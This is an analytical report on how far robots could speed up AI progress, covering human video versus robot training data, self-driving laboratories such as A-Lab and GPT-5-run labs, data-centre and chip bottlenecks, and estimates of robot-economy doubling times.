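If human video teaches robots as well as robot recordings do, the loop matters much less, because developers can improve controllers without selling any robots. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi et al., 2026) compared a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video with one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Both then learned from the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, and the team measured how well they predicted movements in other robot recordings. On familiar tasks the models were almost equal, with errors of 0.0067 for human video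 and 0.0071 for robot data. On unfamiliar tasks, more human video reduced the error from 0.0234 to 0.0204. More robot data made no consistent difference, and the error stayed near 0.025.

The comparison favours human video in two ways. The team kept the test tasks out of the robot data but does not mention doing the same for the human video, which may have shown people doing similar things. People also move faster, so the 100-hour human video dataset contained about 45,000 separate movements, compared with about 8,000 in the 100-hour robot dataset.

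*Open-HumanWAM*, by largely the same team, repeated the comparison and measured task success. When the backgrounds were changed, training on 5,000 hours of human video led to 52% success, 1,000 hours of human video to 48%, and 5,000 hours of robot data to 46%. If people moved faster than robots by as much as in the earlier study, the 1,000 human hours contained about as many movements as the 5,000 robot hours, so speed could explain most of human video's advantage.

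Human video supplements robot data but doesn't completely replace it. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that human recordings helped only after a model had learned from sufficiently varied robot data. They then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human data. In *Open-HumanWAM*, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success on 20 real-world tasks from 20.0% to 30.5% without any task-specific training.

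Generalist AI uses a method between the two. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of training data and declares that robotics is no longer limited by data. *GEN-1* raises the total to half a million hours but acknowledges that the model can't do every task. TagTeam's press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* says the company has relied on people who wear pincers that record their movements. Generalist AI, the company in Sacra's account of the loop, has therefore built up its data mainly by equipping people rather than by deploying robots.

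A successor model needs little data for each new job. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 83% average success on short tasks after training on five minutes of data per task. Needing so little data would make new installations cheaper, as the loop requires, but it would also reduce the advantage of a company that already had many robots recording data.

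### Simulation and learned world models

A simulator uses the laws of physics to calculate what would happen to a robot, so a controller can be trained on thousands of virtual robots at once. This works especially well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result can depend on friction, soft materials and small errors in where a finger touches.

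A learned world model predicts the results of actions from experience instead of from programmed physics. If z(t) is a compact description of the scene at time t and a(t) is the robot's action, the model is a function f with

z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t)).

To plan, a program tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted final scene is closest to the goal. Developers can also test a new controller in the model before risking a real robot. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained a model for these purposes on 44,000 hours of human video.

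Predicting video can also improve the robot's controller. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that predicts video and actions together. The model generalised more than twice as well as the vision-language-action models in the comparison, and it learned from varied robot data without many repeated demonstrations. With both simulation and world models, developers use more computing power to reduce the robot time they need.

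### What 10,000 robots would add

If 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record

10,000 × 2,000 = 20 million hours a year.

Companies already sell roughly that many humanoids a year, so the number of robots is realistic. Few humanoids do regular work yet, so the assumed working hours are too high for now. Still, 20 million hours would far exceed any existing robot dataset.

| Data | Hours | How many times larger 20 million hours is |
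|---|---|---|
| DROID, which 50 people recorded with robots over 12 months | 350 | 57,000 |
| AgiBot World, recorded with 100 robots | 2,976 | 6,700 |
| All public robot data, as estimated in *HumanScale* | about 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Egocentric-100K, video of factory workers | 100,405 | 200 |
| Generalist AI's private data | over 500,000 | 40 |
| HumanNet, human video from the web | 1 million | 20 |

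The amount of ordinary video is larger still. YouTube has long said that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. At that rate, the robots' yearly output would equal four weeks of uploads. Most uploads don't show hands at work, but a small share would be enough to match the robots' output.

Most of the robots' hours would also be repetitive. A robot handling one part every 50 seconds, the pace of Figure's robots at BMW, would record 144,000 nearly identical movements in 2,000 hours.

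*Mind to Hand* (2025) fits a scaling law to robot data in which repeated data become less and less useful. Laws of this type usually have the form

D = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here D is the equivalent amount of new data, U is the amount of distinct data, R is the number of repeats and R* measures how quickly repeats become less useful. If R* is 15, roughly its value for language models, unlimited repetition is equivalent to having at most 16 times as much distinct data.

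If each of the 10,000 robots has 20 hours of distinct experience and repeats it for the rest of the year, U is 200,000 hours and D is about 3.2 million. If groups of 100 robots do the same job, U falls to 2,000 hours and D to 32,000, only slightly more than today's public supply of robot data. The true value of D would be higher in both cases, because the formula applies to exact copies and a robot's repeats differ a little. But the hundredfold difference between the cases shows how much D depends on the number of different jobs and places.

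The slopes in *Open-HumanWAM* with changed backgrounds imply that doubling the data would add only 3 to 5 percentage points to the success rate, even if robot recordings were as useful as varied human video. The loop would continue at the same pace only if each such gain led customers to double the number of robots again. That could happen near a threshold, such as when a robot becomes just reliable enough to work without an operator, but not at every success rate.

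These studies measure what happens when developers train a controller on data they already have. *Teach and Grow* points out that such laws don't directly describe a working robot that keeps learning from its own experience. The best evidence on that kind of learning is Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, which became more reliable with practice. A company with many robots at work would therefore have an advantage in the jobs those robots already do, because their failures show what to fix and human video can't supply those failures.

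### Does robot data improve other AI models?

Evidence that robot data improve AI outside robotics is thin. A good test would give two copies of a language model the same amount of further training, one on robot recordings and the other on ordinary data, and then compare them on mathematics, code, language and spatial puzzles. No one appears to have published such a test on a frontier model.

The closest studies, such as *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), are narrower. That paper reports on a model with 8 billion weights that received further training for robot tasks. Compared with the original model, it lost very little performance on seven general vision benchmarks and improved on two of them, MMMU and ScienceQA, which contain academic questions with pictures. But the original model had no further training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of robot-related data from the effect of additional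 training of any kind.

The training method matters too. *Robot-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones, improved the model's reasoning about robot tasks, while training it to imitate correct answers often made that reasoning worse. *Vlaser* (2025) reports that training on data about physical tasks raised scores on reasoning tests but didn't necessarily improve robot control. If such gains don't reliably carry over even to robot control, they seem even less likely to carry over to mathematics or programming. Much of the data in these studies also consists of questions and answers about scenes, and a company can write those without owning a robot.

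The evidence is stronger for transfer in the opposite direction. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) cites several studies in which image and text data improved robot controllers, as they did for RT-2. So far, robots have benefited more from general AI than general AI has from robots.

### The argument that intelligence needs the physical world

The case for a larger contribution rests on the claim that text can't teach a machine how the world works. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he argued that an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions in order to plan. He called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In an interview with Gamble, an investor in his company, in *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that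 today's models are useful but denied that they lead to human-level intelligence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a cofounder of World Labs, calls spatial intelligence the next frontier of AI, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*.

LeCun supports his view by comparing text with vision. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he estimates that the internet's public text amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a child's visual cortex receives as much data in the first four years of life. Those years contain about 16,000 waking hours, so the child receives about 1.7 megabytes a second. By the same measure, 10,000 robots would take in as much data in a year as 1,250 children do in their first four years. However, successive moments of vision are almost identical, so counting bytes greatly exaggerates how much there is to learn from them.

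The progress of frontier models in 2026 counts against the strongest version of the argument for robot experience. Claude Mythos 5 redesigned quantum circuits, and Gemini 4 agents wrote quantum programs and proved them correct. Both tasks combined mathematics, programming and research, and neither required a robot.

Developers generally describe these models' training data only in broad terms, such as web pages, licensed material and text written by other models. These descriptions give no sign that robot recordings are important, but they don't rule it out, especially at Google, which also builds robot models on Gemini.

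LeCun could reply that a computer can check answers in mathematics and code, whereas the physical world is uncertain and only partly observable. AI's successes in these fields don't refute his claim about human-level intelligence, but they weaken the case that robots will amplify AI progress. AI systems need skill in mathematics, programming and research to improve AI software, and those skills are advancing without any visible contribution from robots.

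Even if LeCun is right about world models, training them may take few robots. V-JEPA 2, which researchers at Meta published in 2025 while he worked there, learns "largely by observation", according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Its developers used over a million hours of video but less than 62 hours of robot recordings, an amount that 10,000 working robots would produce in about 22 seconds.

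## Robots that run experiments

Robots can also take over the physical part of research. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, usually to find a material, a chemical recipe or a protein with a desired property. A typical laboratory links robot arms, furnaces or pipetting machines and does one kind of experiment. Few use humanoids. These laboratories could speed up AI progress if they led to better chips, memory, cooling or power supplies.

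### How the software chooses an experiment

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle, which for a new battery material might look like this:

1. A statistical model summarises what the laboratory knows so far, such as how conductivity depends on the ingredients and the furnace temperature.
2. The software uses the model to choose the next experiment, or a batch of them.
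3. Robots mix the ingredients, heat the sample and measure it.
4. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

Almost all self-driving laboratories handle the second step with Bayesian optimisation. For every untested recipe, the model gives a predicted result μ and a standard deviation σ, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. A common rule picks the recipe with the highest expected improvement on y*, the best result so far:

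EI = (μ − y*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − y*)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed random number falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose the best recipe so far scores 100. The model predicts 110 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 10, and 90 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 50. The expected improvement is 10.8 for A and 15.3 for B, so the software tries B first. B has only a 42% chance of beating the record, compared with 84% for A, but it could beat the record by much more. If B then scores 60, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes, and the software probably tries A next.

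### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known self-driving laboratory is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It mixes and heats powders, then identifies the products by X-ray diffraction, where the angles of the scattered X-rays show how the atoms are arranged. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* summarises the original claim that A-Lab made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

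In 2024, a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued in *PRX Energy* that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The computer predictions used to choose its targets assigned each element its own positions in the crystal. In real samples, similar metals often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of the resulting compounds. The two arrangements can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, so automated analysis can confuse them.

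In a later *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science, and replaced the word with "inorganic" in the title. The team dropped one compound that had been in the software's training data and re-examined the other 40 by hand. It confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive. The robots therefore made about 63% of the remaining targets, which is a good result for automated chemistry. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that a robot laboratory can discover dozens of new materials in under three weeks.

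A-Lab has since produced data whose value doesn't depend on novelty. For *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), it ran 1,035 reactions to study the temperatures at which powders begin to react. The robots recovered a powder in all but 26 cases, and 1,000 samples were good enough to analyse.

### Language models that direct laboratories

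In late 2025 researchers put OpenAI's GPT-5 in charge of a second Berkeley laboratory, which works inside a sealed box of nitrogen because its materials react with moist air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 53-day search for solid battery electrolytes, materials that conduct lithium ions between the electrodes. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and GPT-5 designed the other 263. One GPT-5 agent looked for odd results and proposed experiments to explain them. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to new combinations of metals. People still sealed the samples for X-ray measurement.

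The team counted a sample as a success if it had the intended crystal structure and a conductivity above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre. One of GPT-5's first 75 samples succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of its last 75 (5.33%). If the true success rate had not changed, chance would produce an increase at least this large almost one time in five. None of the 77 initial samples succeeded, but the team had designed them to test the equipment and provide varied data, so they don't show how well human chemists would have done.

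The agents' reasoning was sometimes useful. One early sample of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine conducted poorly because the powders had not fully reacted at 450 °C. An agent noticed leftover ingredients and raised the temperature in steps to 550 °C, and a closely related sample went on to have the campaign's highest conductivity, 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre. Established electrolytes of this general type reach about 1, so the search did not find a better battery material. Another promising composition contained 15% to 30% of an unwanted compound already known to conduct well, and the agents never managed to remove it without losing the conductivity.

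The largest experiment of this kind was in biology. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates with hundreds of tiny reactions, a program checked that the robots could carry them out, and the results went back to GPT-5. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 in an earlier study, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

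It is unclear how much of this gain came from GPT-5. Halfway through, people improved the extract and the DNA, gave the model internet access and showed it the earlier study, and performance then jumped. The cost per litre was about $390 lower than in the earlier study, but the ingredients other than extract and DNA had cost only about $140 a litre in that study. At least $250 of the saving therefore came from using less extract and DNA, and the standard protocol set those amounts. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 from the earlier study's figures instead of running its recipe with their own materials, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the effect of better recipes from that of better extract. The evidence that the model was reliable is stronger, since only two of its 480 main plates had serious design errors.

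Automated laboratories can be fast without a language model. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free light-emitting crystals brighter. It ran the reactions in small droplets flowing through a tube, and an algorithm adjusted the ingredients, temperature and reaction time after each measurement.

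Language models may help more with setting up a laboratory, which usually takes specialist engineers. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues used AI agents to write control software and robot skills, test them in simulation and refine them on real equipment. People set the goals and approved the plans. The resulting system made quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 wells through 19 robotic stages. The team has not yet tested whether reusing these skills reduces engineering work.

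### Faster experiments and better discoveries

A self-driving laboratory can do more experiments per day, need fewer experiments to reach a goal, or find something better than people would have found. Headline figures often lump these benefits together. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures that help distinguish the second benefit from the third. The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments needed to reach the same result, so if random choices take 60 and the algorithm takes 10, the factor is 6. The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments.

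The median acceleration factor in the published studies is 6. This probably overstates the advantage over a good chemist, because the most common comparison is with random choices. Most tests also replayed old data instead of running new experiments, and only 40% of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined measured the advantage. In one of the few tests with new experiments, Bayesian optimisation found four times as many good solar-cell films in 85 attempts as evenly spread trials did.

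The gains from faster robots and better algorithms multiply. If robots do ten times as many experiments a day and the algorithm needs a sixth as many, the laboratory reaches its target 60 times sooner. But it can only find materials within the range of recipes people gave it to search, and a material that scores well on one property may still be too unstable or expensive to use. *Return on Experiment* (2026) adds that the usual measures don't show how much a laboratory learns for the resources it uses.

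### Where the time goes

Amdahl's law shows how much faster a laboratory runs when one step speeds up. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports measured times for ScatterLab, a nanoparticle synthesis laboratory that takes about 17 minutes per experiment.

| Step | Time | Overall speed-up if the step took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, including 5 minutes under a lamp | 9 minutes | 2.13x |
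| Washing the equipment | 3.5 minutes | 1.26x |
| Measurement | 2 minutes | 1.13x |
| Analysis and choice of the next experiment | 2 minutes | 1.13x |

Even an infinitely fast AI model would make this laboratory only 13% faster. The team estimates that overlapping some steps and adding a second set of synthesis equipment would halve the time per experiment.

The effect is stronger in the Berkeley battery laboratory. The robots need 76 minutes to dispense, mix and grind each sample, while heating takes 21 hours. Even if the robots worked instantly, a sample would be ready only 6% sooner. More furnaces would produce more samples but would not shorten the agents' wait for a result. The two furnaces hold six samples each, enough for almost 14 samples a day, yet the campaign averaged fewer than seven. Samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating.

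Measurement can also limit how fast robots run experiments. In *Modular, Multi-Robot Integration of Laboratories* (2023), X-ray scans took eight of the nine hours that robots needed for a rack of eight samples. According to AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*, laboratories that run reactions in a continuous flow have often waited 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement of a ten-minute reaction because the flow has to settle first.

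Faster computing helps most where the physical steps take seconds. The laboratory in *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) heats narrow stripes of a thin film with a laser. Heating takes 15 seconds and collecting the X-ray data about 8, but the whole cycle averages two minutes, mostly because of computation. Instant analysis would make the laboratory about five times faster, but another step would soon limit its speed. When *Using Scalable Computer Vision to Automate High-throughput Semiconductor Characterization* (2023) cut the analysis of 100 semiconductor films from 255 minutes to 3, preparing the starting chemicals became the slowest step.

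### From a laboratory to a chip factory

Most of these experiments have little to do with AI hardware. Making proteins more cheaply, for example, doesn't improve a chip. Better battery electrolytes could help data centres store power and smooth out sudden changes in demand, although operators can already buy batteries that do this. New alloys or heat-conducting materials might improve cooling. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Radical AI can make and test more than 25 alloys a day. The company's investors include Nvidia's venture arm.

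New semiconductor and memory materials would affect AI more directly, because they could make chips faster or reduce the energy used to move data. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery* describes an automated platform for growing semiconductor films. Testing every combination of three settings each for temperature, curing time, solvent, starting chemicals and concentration would take 3⁵ = 243 experiments, which suits a robot well. However, films made with solvents are more like those in experimental solar cells than the layers of a transistor, which chip makers mostly deposit from vapour.

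A promising material still has a long way to go before it reaches a chip factory:

1. Researchers find a way to deposit it as a thin, even layer across a silicon wafer 30 centimetres wide.
2. They build test transistors or memory cells and check for leaking current, defects and wear.
3. Engineers fit the new layer into a manufacturing process with many hundreds of steps. It has to survive the heat and chemicals of every later step without contaminating the machines.
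4. The factory runs trial wafers until enough of the chips work, then orders equipment and increases production.

Robots could speed up the first two stages, though *Inside a self-driving lab for materials discovery* points out that making and testing devices takes time on top of the search for the material. The later stages depend on the factory, where a wafer takes about three months to go through all the steps. Engineers can therefore complete only about four successive full trials a year, although they can test individual steps more quickly.

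In the past, new chip materials took years to reach the market even after they were shown to work. Chip makers had been looking since the 1990s for an insulator to replace silicon dioxide. Intel announced in 2003 that it had made high-performance transistors with a new insulator, and began selling chips with the hafnium-based material in 2007. IBM started research on copper wiring in the 1980s and shipped its first copper chips in 1998. The type of magnetic cell used in modern MRAM, a memory that keeps its data without power, worked at room temperature in 1995 and reached the market in 2006.

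At the pace of Intel's insulator, a material that works in test transistors today would reach customers in late 2030, and one that a self-driving laboratory had just discovered would take longer. Rock-Torcivia repeats a research firm's claim that AI could, in some cases, shorten materials development from the usual 10 to 20 years to one or two. For a chip material, this would also require much faster factory trials, which laboratory robots don't provide.

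### Why most AI research needs no laboratory

An AI researcher who wants to test a new training method changes some code, trains a small model and compares its scores with the old method's. The whole experiment runs on a computer, so a developer with enough chips can run thousands of versions at once. The supply of chips limits this work, so a laboratory robot can help only by eventually making chips better or cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) similarly contrasts mathematics and parts of physics, where researchers can often check ideas without touching the physical world, with biology, where they need a laboratory.

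Supporters of laboratory robots can reply that physical experiments will matter more as AI speeds up mental work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2026) models a 36-month research project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are for biological processes that nobody can speed up.

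| | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 25x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work at today's speed | 36 months | 27.4 months |
| Mental work 100x faster | 12.2 months | 3.6 months |

Faster laboratory work alone speeds up the project by a factor of 1.3. Once AI has made the mental work 100 times faster, the same laboratory improvement cuts the remaining time by a factor of 3.4. Automation therefore becomes more valuable as AI improves, until the three fixed months make up most of the project. The 25-fold figure is uncertain, and seven of the eight biomedical researchers the team consulted thought it was too high for carrying out experiments.

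This reply is convincing for chip research but much less so for AI software. If AI systems could produce unlimited ideas for better training methods, developers would run short of computing power to test them, and more laboratory robots would not help. In chip research, the delays would be in laboratories and factories, so faster laboratories would remove some of them. But if a new material takes ten years to reach production and four of those years are factory work that can't be sped up, even instant thinking and laboratory experiments would make the process only 2.5 times faster.

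## Robots that build chips, data centres and more robots

AI developers would benefit from more chips of today's designs as soon as they installed them, whereas a new chip material takes years to reach a factory. Robots could in principle increase the supply of chips by building chip factories, power plants and data centres. They could also build more robots, which would speed up all of this work.

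### What limits the growth of compute

The leading AI developers are already adding computing power very quickly without such robots. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. That would be 2.5 to 3 times their capacity a year earlier, and about four times the computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt.

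Data centre builders are struggling to keep up. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at an October trade forum named power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as limits on AI infrastructure alongside chips. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that developers may complete only half of their planned capacity in the near term.

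Robots could relieve part of the power shortage. Installing solar panels is repetitive work, and factories that make turbines and transformers could use more labour. But robots can't issue permits or approve a grid connection. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and the company issued a legal notice to protect itself in case the project stalled. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, though, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the US can add enough power, and that memory and lithography machines will be harder to get.

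AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. It takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to the newsletter *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*. The manufacturer Micron attributes the memory shortage partly to a lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and to how long they take to build. Construction robots could help build cleanrooms faster.

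Robots could help most directly with the shortage of construction workers, one of the many industry problems listed in Killian's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (2026). Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* reports a trade association's estimate that US construction needs 349,000 more workers in 2026. An electrician in Texas said data-centre sites pay at least three times what he can offer. In the UK, every respondent to an industry survey reported a shortage of qualified mechanical, electrical and plumbing workers, according to *Data centre construction driving costs up in UK construction market*.

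If each robot did the work of one person, filling the US gap would take about 349,000 robots, more than 20 times as many humanoids as manufacturers made in 2025. Electrical and plumbing work is also difficult for robots because every site is different and a small mistake can be dangerous.

The most specialised limit on new chip factories is the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and Patel expects its output to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030. More robots could help assemble the machines, but ASML also depends on suppliers with rare skills, such as the makers of the machines' extremely smooth mirrors.

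### How much manual work is left

Machines already do most of the handling in a modern chip factory. Sealed pods carry wafers along tracks under the ceiling, and each machine loads and processes them automatically. People mainly repair equipment, install new machines and adjust the process when too many chips fail. The chipmaker TSMC took in about $90 billion in 2024 with roughly 84,000 employees, or more than $1 million per employee, so wages are only a modest share of what its customers pay. General-purpose robots could take over some maintenance, but they would do little to shorten the three months a wafer spends in the factory.

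Data centres involve more manual work. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre cost trends* divides the construction cost of a liquid-cooled centre into electrical systems (48%), mechanical systems such as cooling (33%), the building itself (9%) and the contractor's overheads and fees (10%). The electrical and mechanical figures include equipment, so they don't show how much is spent on wages.

These percentages also leave out the servers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) that a server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, and that its share of the building, power, cooling and networking adds $150,000, or 35% of the total. If wages made up 40% of that $150,000, which is probably too high, manual labour would be about 14% of the full cost. Robots that did all this work for free would let a developer buy 16%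 more computing power with the same money. If effective compute grows 15x a year, that one-off gain would bring AI progress forward by about three weeks.

Saving time could matter more than saving money, though developers rarely publish how much of a schedule depends on manual work. If the schedule depended on manual work for one year of a two-year project, and robots did that work twice as fast, the data centre would open six months early. But if the developer also had to wait two years for a gas turbine, the data centre would open no earlier.

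### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Much larger gains would be possible if robots could reproduce the whole industrial system, including themselves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call a rough research note, examines this possibility. It assumes that AI can already do the cognitive work that people do, and can control a robot as well as people control their bodies. The argument therefore concerns how quickly physical production could grow after AI reaches that level, and can't explain how AI would reach it.

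In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems give them advice, coordinate their tasks and reorganise factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better guidance would double each worker's output, that better-run organisations would triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these give

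2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round to about 10 times today's physical output.

The factor of three comes from the gap between top firms and average ones, and it looks high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only a third of the variation to things AI could plausibly improve, such as management. That suggests a gain of perhaps 1.2x, which would lower the total to about 5x. The comparison is imperfect because Binder counts all inputs, including machinery, not just labour. But doubling the workforce would also require more tools and materials, so even 5x could be hard to reach quickly.

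In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Many kinds of machines, spread across many factories, would together make every part the system needs, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The robot doubling time is how long robots and their factories would take to double the number of robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that a fully automated system would initially take about one year.

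The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger structures. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones: fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as a limit on how fast robot populations could eventually double. These animals show that rapid reproduction is physically possible, but nobody knows how to design a fly-sized machine that could help rebuild an industrial economy.

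### How Davidson and Hadshar reach one year

Their first method compares what factories produce with what it costs to build them. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (The note prints billions, but the figures are trillions.) If all that value took the form of new equipment and buildings, the stock would double in

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years.

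Wages make up roughly half of production costs, and replacing workers with robots would also cost money. Davidson and Hadshar think that running the factories day and night would more than offset that cost. They then assume highly capable AI would make the factories two to four times as productive, which reduces the doubling time to between 6 and 12 months.

The one-year result therefore depends on a productivity gain that nobody has measured. Without that gain, the same data give about two years. The calculation also treats all manufacturing as interchangeable, although a factory that makes cereal can't produce machine tools.

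The second method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But building robots that fast would cost more than $100,000 each, because that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If a factory lasts ten years, each year's robots normally carry a tenth of its cost. If the robot population doubles every year, the factories have to double too, and each year's robots carry the full cost of the new ones. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year or less because AI would do the design and management work cheaply.

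This method values robot labour at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. On the other hand, the robots' earnings wouldn't have to fund their growth at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that high returns would attract outside investors until the market was saturated.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method. The conclusion in their appendix is also less firm than the one in the main text, with an initial doubling time "on the order of a few years".

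### Binder's calculation from US industry data

In August 2026, Binder, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, presented a more detailed calculation with a similar result. He used US government input-output tables from 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Other tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If people consume nothing and reinvest everything, output has three uses:

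x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is the output that industries use up as materials and parts, and Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, so gKx is the new capacity an economy must add to grow at rate g. A computer finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

With only one industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − A − D)/K. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 7 cents of equipment and requires 70 cents of equipment and buildings. Then g = 0.43/0.70 = 0.61 a year, and the doubling time is ln 2/0.61, or about 14 months.

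Binder's result for the real tables is also 0.61, if labour is free and factories keep their present hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* then adds more realistic costs one at a time. Converted from growth rates, the doubling times in months are:

| Cost added at each stage | Present working hours | Day and night, with normal stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
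| Robots and AI hardware | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and installation | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption by people | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time because Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers. If both the robots and the computing needed to replace workers cost ten times as much, the doubling time with day-and-night operation rises from 11 months to 18. Consumption matters much more, because the economy can't reinvest what people consume.

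In an economy growing this fast, construction would make up about 20% of output, compared with under 5% today, and machinery would make up 17%, compared with 1%. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the transition and finds that energy production would take about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again. Even if full automation had begun in late 2026, the first doubling would have come around the end of 2030.

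Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker support than it appears. They credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Both calculations also assume that AI can do all the necessary cognitive work. Binder says that current systems "are not close" to this and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Binder thinks the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months with production methods better suited to robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* describes removing offices and other things only people need, using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and bringing back older methods that needed more labour but less machinery.

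At such speeds, construction delays matter more. If new capital takes τ years to start working, and would grow at rate p without any delay, the actual growth rate satisfies

g = p × e^(−gτ).

For p = 0.8 and no delay, capital doubles in 10 months. With a two-year delay, which is realistic for a chip factory, it takes 22 months. Making the equipment ten times as productive would cut the doubling time to 1 month without the delay, but only to 8 months with it. Binder assumes that AI would shorten most building times, but notes that concrete still needs time to set and a new chip factory needs time to reduce its share of faulty chips.

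### How fast robot production grows now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, bases its answer on current factories and supply chains. It assumes that people still run the factories and mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots, so it examines how an industrial explosion might begin rather than how fast it might become.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
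|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
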